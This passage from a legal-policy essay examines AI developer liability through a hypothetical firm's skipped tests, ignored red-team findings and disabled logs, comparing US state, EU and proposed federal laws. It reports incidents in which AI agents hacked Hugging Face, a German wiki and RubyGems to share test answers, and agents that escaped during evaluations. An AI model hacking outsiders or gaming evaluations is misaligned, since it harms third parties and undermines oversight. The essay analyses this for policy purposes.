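The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a company fails to publish a required document, report a serious incident or follow its own framework. The attorney general does not have to prove that anyone knew of the violation or intended it. In variant A, assuming Northfold is large enough for the law to apply, it broke the law by cancelling a study that its framework required, whether the chief executive was in a hurry or afraid of the answer. But the study and any safeguards cost an average of $5 million in the earlier calculation, so a company that cared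 only about money would rather pay the $1 million fine.

SB 53 also forbids a company from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of its models or about whether it is following its framework. It exempts statements that were both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". Suppose Northfold cancels the study and then announces that its model gives no help with biological weapons. The chief executive may sincerely believe this, but saying so after she had read the biologists' memo was hardly reasonable. Because the exception requires reasonableness as well as good faith, it works much like a negligence standard, and she cannot qualify for it by avoiding the evidence.

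The act is less useful in variant B because it doesn't prohibit releasing a dangerous model. If Northfold promised in its framework to hold back a model with these test results, the release was a violation. If it promised only to consider the results, it could release the model lawfully and publish a truthful summary of what its testers found. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to promise less.

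### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In variant B, Northfold would probably have violated that rule on the day of the release, before any attack, and the state would not have had to prove recklessness. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's SB 53. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The act would treat variants A and B much as SB 53 does.

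Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor who compared Northfold's framework with its records would notice the missing study in variant A even if nobody had been hurt. An audit would reveal much less if the auditor checked only whether Northfold had followed its framework, because the framework might call for a study with only eight volunteers. The audit might also come months after the release.

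### Incidents too small to report

All three states require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but few incidents qualify. According to *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026), the laws cover incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, or that involve deception that materially increases catastrophic risks. California's definition also includes a loss of control that injures or kills someone. The attacker in the Northfold example killed several people on purpose, so the company might not have to report the attack.

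California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that switches off its logs, as in variant C, may also postpone its deadline.

Slabe cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that the state laws arguably did not require a report even on the attack on Hugging Face. Two months before that attack, OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems to share test answers. OpenAI did not disclose those incidents until outside researchers uncovered them. If a law had required the company to look for and report smaller incidents, regulators could have learned of the problem before July. States have had to use other powers. In August 2026, Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI under the state's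 consumer protection laws, after 15 states had demanded records.

Two House bills would widen these duties. The FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require transparency reports, incident reports and independent audits. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow down, suspend or shut down a dangerous model, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Representative Lieu's office. It would also require developers to report serious incidents and preserve forensic records, with civil penalties of up to $20 million a day. Those penalties could deter an executive from switching off the logs if the duty to preserve records also requires a company to keep creating them.

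### The European Union's duty to evaluate

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them, whether or not the developers have promised to. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, which is similar to red-teaming. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

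If Northfold sold its model in Europe, it would violate the duty to evaluate in variant A and probably the duty to mitigate in variant B. The European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. An incident that leads, even indirectly, to a single death counts as a serious incident. Under a voluntary code of practice that the Commission endorsed, a developer reports a death within ten days of learning that its model was involved.

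Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company that "intentionally or negligently" breaks these rules. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. Negligence is enough to justify a fine, though Northfold's motive for cancelling the study might affect the amount.

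The company may also be unable to avoid liability by blaming a manager who hid the danger. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a data protection case, the EU's Court of Justice held that regulators need not show that a company's management knew of the violation. The fines in that case, like those under the AI Act, required intention or negligence. If the court reads the AI Act the same way, Northfold could be liable in the earlier example, where a manager toned down the engineer's report and the chief executive never opened it.

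The EU's rules come much closer than the American ones to imposing a duty to find out. They still leave room for argument about which methods reflect the state of the art, and the Commission has been able to impose fines for only a few months. The rules also focus on models placed on the European market, so they may not cover experimental models used only inside a company, such as some of those that attacked Hugging Face.

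### Making developers liable when their agents hack

Paul Ohm, a law professor, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that the reports on the Hugging Face attack would read like an indictment containing a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who act knowingly or intentionally. Prosecutors must be prepared to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Johnson explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) that nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack anyone. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the current statute.

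Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, argues that only the first company whose agents broke out could say it did not know they were able to, and that after several incidents, a company responsible for another has acted at least knowingly. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests, each with a 1-in-2,000 chance that an agent hacks an outsider. It should expect about five intrusions, and the chance of at least one is over 99%. It is then practically certain that somebody will be hacked, but the developer does not know who or when. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that this general knowledge is enough.

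Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would change the statute to make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). According to a Taiwanese news report, prosecutors would have to prove that a developer knew or should have known that its agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place to prevent this, or that an operator knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage (葉, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, 2026).

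The rule for developers would remove most of the benefit of skipping a test. Suppose Northfold's staff had warned about hacking instead of biology, and management had cancelled the test for it. A prosecutor would not need to show that the chief executive thought the danger highly probable, or that she meant to stay ignorant. The warning would be good evidence that Northfold should have known. Almost any developer of a leading model now knows that the model can hack, so most of these cases would be about whether the safeguards were reasonable.

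The rule for operators is harder to apply if the bill's wording matches the summary. Knowing that damage will follow is a more culpable state of mind than recklessness, and the law does not recognise an AI agent as having a mind that could be reckless. Congress could avoid the confusion by using a test of whether the operator consciously disregarded the risk.

The bill would also criminalize something close to ordinary carelessness. Murphy has said executives could go to prison. The *Model Penal Code* requires a gross failure of care even for criminal negligence, so a court might try to read the bill more narrowly. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, the senators who support liability argue it would give companies more reason to prevent attacks. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's position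 puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

### What other bills would require people to prove

The GUARD Act would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to commit self-harm or violence. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Senator Hawley's office. As introduced, the bill required proof that the company knew of the danger or recklessly disregarded it. Under that standard, an executive who was warned of the danger and cancelled the test for it could be guilty, but one who had never suspected a problem could not.

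The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and make developers civilly liable for a "failure to exercise reasonable care" that causes harm, as quoted in Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). Durbin argued that opening the courts to victims would force companies to design products with safety in mind, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. This standard does not reward ignorance, but it adds little to what Northfold's victims could already argue in a state negligence claim. The Act's main benefit would be to settle whether software counts as a product.

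Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for people harmed by an AI model they never used to sue its developer, as Wu reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The senators had not published a text by mid-September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Reuters described the plan as requiring developers to mitigate *known* major risks. If the final duty covers only known risks, Northfold would violate it in variant B but could argue in variant A that it knew of nothing to mitigate. Extending the duty to risks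 that a reasonable developer would have discovered would remove that defense.

With the power to block a release, the government could act without proving anyone's state of mind, but only if it had reliable test results. The senators disagree about who should run the tests. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts who would verify and test the models.

The harshest penalties are in a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). It would also pause advanced AI development until a regulator had set safety rules. People who broke the law would face "not more than 20 years in prison" and companies a "corporate death penalty" (quoted in TechSpot, *New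 Bernie Sanders bill would ban superintelligent AI*, 2026). The quoted language mentions no mental state, but it probably would not create strict liability, because the U.S. Supreme Court usually presumes that a crime with a severe penalty requires a guilty mind. Prosecutors might therefore have to prove that a developer knew its system met the definition of superintelligence. A developer that had avoided measuring the system's abilities could then benefit from its ignorance, unless the new department tested the system itself.

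Florida's attorney general is seeking new criminal penalties, but how much they would add to existing law depends on the mental state they require. If they required intent to help the criminal, prosecutors would face the same difficulty as in his current investigation of OpenAI, while a recklessness standard would make it much easier to prosecute a company in variant B.

### Failing to prevent harm

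Under section 7 of the UK's Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, even if no director knew. The company has a defence if it proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. In 2018, a London jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment company that had discovered bribes by its managing director and reported them to the authorities. The company had argued that a business of its size didn't need elaborate procedures.

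Parliament later created similar offences for tax evasion and fraud. In a fraud case, the prosecution must prove that a person associated with a large organisation committed fraud intending to benefit it. The organisation then has to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that its prevention procedures were reasonable.

Slabe would adapt the fraud offence to AI. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a set threshold, and that the defendant company had developed and deployed the system. Internal use would count as deployment. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing such harm, or from materially assisting or encouraging it. Prosecutors would not need to identify a guilty employee or show that the system's behaviour met the definition of a crime such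 as hacking.

This would greatly weaken Northfold's position in all three variants. In variant A, it would have to show that cancelling the study was reasonable, and the gap in the evidence would hurt the company instead of the prosecution. In variant B, it would have to defend overriding the testers. In variant C, it would have to explain why it turned off a working safeguard.

Slabe considers but rejects making developers criminally liable regardless of their precautions, because convicting a careful company would weaken the moral condemnation that a conviction is supposed to express. He describes his own proposal as a negligence offense with the burden of proof reversed. A company could still be convicted when the evidence of its carefulness was evenly balanced, which is a serious departure from proof beyond reasonable doubt. The departure is easier to accept when a company faces a fine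 than when an executive faces prison, and easier to justify because the company controls the evidence, as in the motel drowning case.

The US Congress has made it a crime for a bank to willfully fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, and TD Bank pleaded guilty in a case based on such failures in 2024. This law is a precedent for punishing a failure of prevention, but not for doing so without a guilty mind, because it requires willfulness.

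The offense requires harm above the threshold, so the proposal would not cover a developer that skipped its tests but happened to avoid causing that much harm. Companies might also write procedures mainly to impress a jury. Slabe accepts that such offenses rarely lead to convictions and sees their purpose as changing how companies behave.

### Paying developers to look, or charging them for not looking

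Ramakrishnan suggests four changes that legislatures could make to civil liability. A developer that lost a lawsuit would pay extra damages if it had not discovered and disclosed the harmful incident, or had not taken reasonable steps to do so. This rule would apply to Northfold in variant C, because the executive switched off the system that might have revealed the attack. A losing developer would also pay extra if it had not periodically hired competent, independent outsiders to investigate its risks.

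If a developer had hired no such outsiders, its officers and directors would be personally liable after a catastrophe. This liability is meant for disasters that would bankrupt the company anyway. An executive's savings would compensate very few victims, but the threat of losing those savings might still affect a decision to cancel a test. Companies would probably try to insure their executives against this liability, which would weaken the threat unless the legislature restricted the insurance.

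The last suggestion would punish a developer for failing to use a precaution that at least one comparable developer used, if the omission plausibly led to the catastrophe. A company that invented a good safeguard would put pressure on its rivals to adopt it. The rule could also push developers into copying safeguards that don't suit their models.

The earlier calculation can be used to compare these remedies with others. In the version used here, testing costs Northfold $11 million on average, because its safeguards do not prevent all of the harm and its test records lead to punitive damages. The comparison assumes that victims of an untested release have a 45% chance of winning.

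| Rule added to ordinary negligence | Expected cost of testing | Expected cost of not testing |
|---|---|---|
| None | $11 million | $9 million |
| A certain $1 million fine for skipping the test | $11 million | $10 million |
| A 20% chance of a $30 million fine for skipping the test | $11 million | $15 million |
| Extra damages equal to the compensation for skipping the test | $11 million | $18 million |
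| No punitive damages for a company that tests and acts on the result | $7 million | $9 million |
| No liability at all for a company that tests and acts on the result | $5 million | $9 million |

Every rule except the $1 million fine would persuade Northfold to run the study. The extra damages work only if victims have a reasonable chance of winning. If that chance fell to 10%, as it might after an open release, skipping the test would cost just $4 million even with the extra damages. A fine for skipping the test is more dependable because it does not require an attack, a victim or proof of causation. Freeing Northfold from all liability would cost the company the least, but it would leave victims to bear $2 million of harm on average.

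Ramakrishnan himself doubts that changes to liability would be enough. He points out that liability can encourage recklessness after a disaster, since a developer that expects to lose everything in court has little to lose by taking further risks to earn its way out. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and must give independent parties the power to check that they have done so before anyone gets hurt. In 2024, he argued in the Wall Street Journal that such regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, but he now writes that they are emerging.

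### Safe harbors and the problem of poor tests

Safe harbors for good practice already exist in other areas. Since 2018, for example, Ohio has given companies a defense to some data breach claims if they follow a recognized cybersecurity standard.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits companies from developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. Its safe harbor protects a company that discovers its own violation through testing, including red-teaming. This protection is narrow because a violation requires intent, and a company that intended its system to encourage crime would rarely need testing to discover the violation. Northfold would not need the defense, because it never intended the attack.

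Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would protect developers from some claims over the professional use of AI if they published information about their models. Developers would lose the protection if they acted recklessly. This exception could discourage testing, because a developer would risk losing its protection if it had seen an alarming result but might keep it if it had never tested. Requiring an adequate test as a condition of protection would avoid this problem.

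The test would have to be sensitive enough to detect the danger. Suppose a model raises a beginner's chance of completing a laboratory task from 10% to 50%. If four volunteers used the model and four did not, the difference would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if all four succeeded with the model and all four failed without it. The chance of that is about 4% (0.5⁴ × 0.9⁴). A study with 80 volunteers would detect the same effect well over 90% of the time. A legislature could deny protection based on any study that was unlikely to detect a dangerous effect of a stated size. It could also require an outside evaluator to approve the design before testing started, which would make it harder for a company to choose a weak test after receiving a warning.

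### Keeping test results out of court

Legislatures could also limit how plaintiffs use a developer's tests. Federal law prevents people from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in a suit for damages, so that investigators can look for causes without deciding who should pay. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 similarly protects certain analyses that hospitals prepare to learn from their mistakes. In both cases, victims can still get many of the underlying facts, such as those in medical records.

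Northfold's victims might have no such alternative, because the uplift study could be their only good evidence of what the model could do before the attack. Complete protection would also keep the red-teamers' results in variant B out of court, and those are the best evidence of recklessness. A narrower rule could let victims use test results to prove causation and claim compensation, and bar their use for punitive damages only if the company had responded reasonably. Northfold would have no protection in variant B because it did not respond reasonably.

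Under the narrower rule, Northfold would have to decide whether to run the study before knowing how a judge would view its response, so its lawyers could not promise that the results would be legally safe. The rule would work better if a regulator could approve the response at the time.

### Protecting staff who report a skipped test

SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects them when they tell the authorities or their managers that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the act. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously. Northfold's red-teamers qualify, but its two biologists might not if their usual job is to help improve the model. The biologists might still rely on California's general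 whistleblower law, since cancelling a required study violates SB 53.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would extend whistleblower protection nationally. Such laws are useful against willful blindness because when an executive cancels a study, the staff who asked for it still know why they wanted it and can report their concerns. The laws are less useful if the company hasn't let anyone look closely enough to become worried. Executives might also respond by telling fewer people about suspected dangers, which would leave fewer potential whistleblowers and make the problem less likely to be fixed.

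### Vague rules and excessive caution

Many of these proposals depend on words such as "reasonable". An engineer cannot tell from "reasonable safeguards" how many red-teamers to hire or how strong a filter should be, and the U.S. Constitution requires a criminal law to give fair notice of what it forbids. Courts have long applied similar language to doctors and drivers, but practice in those fields is more settled. Official standards would help. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a House bill of September 2026, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidance on securing AI agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). The standards would include tamper-proof logs of what agents do. They would be mostly voluntary, but a jury could still treat a company's failure to follow them as evidence of carelessness. Because standards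 may become outdated quickly, compliance should not automatically excuse a developer that knows they have become inadequate.

Critics also fear that liability will make developers too cautious. Reason argues that the AI LEAD Act and another Hawley bill would set back American AI and the economy. The other bill, written with Senator Richard Blumenthal, would create a risk evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and make developers submit information about advanced systems before deploying them, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office. Delaying a model that would speed up medical research could do considerable harm. As in the earlier calculation, though, a duty to test can burden society less than a rule that forces developers to add safeguards to every model.

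Criminal liability for hacking by AI agents could discourage testing in another way. If executives could go to prison whenever a cybersecurity evaluation went wrong, as OpenAI's evaluation did in July, they might run fewer evaluations and know less about what their models can do when they release them. The Hawley–Murphy bill partly addresses this problem by punishing only developers that lack reasonable safeguards. Congress could go further and protect a developer that tested in a sealed environment, watched its agents closely and reported any escape immediately.

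### Whether federal law will override the states

In 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill Senator Cruz's proposal for a long pause on state AI regulation, a vote that Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) describes as nearly unanimous. President Trump then issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

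Congress has passed few AI laws. As of August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list of bills, showed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which concerns intimate images published without consent. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that states have meanwhile continued to write their own rules.

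The Senate negotiators' draft would override state AI laws. The AI LEAD Act would override state laws only where they conflict with it, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 are laws about AI, whereas negligence is a general rule that also applies to AI. An override limited to laws about AI might therefore remove the states' testing and reporting duties but leave Northfold's victims free to sue.

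Federal approval of a model could still give its developer a defense. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal approval of a heart catheter prevented a patient from suing its manufacturer under stricter state rules. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it let a patient sue a drug company although regulators had approved the drug's warning label. The medical device statute expressly overrides conflicting state requirements, while the drug statute had no such provision for those claims. If Congress wrote the AI bill like the device statute, a developer could lose much of its reason to keep looking for dangers once the government had cleared a model. If its staff then found a danger that the official tests had missed and the developer chose to ignore it, the victims might be unable to sue.
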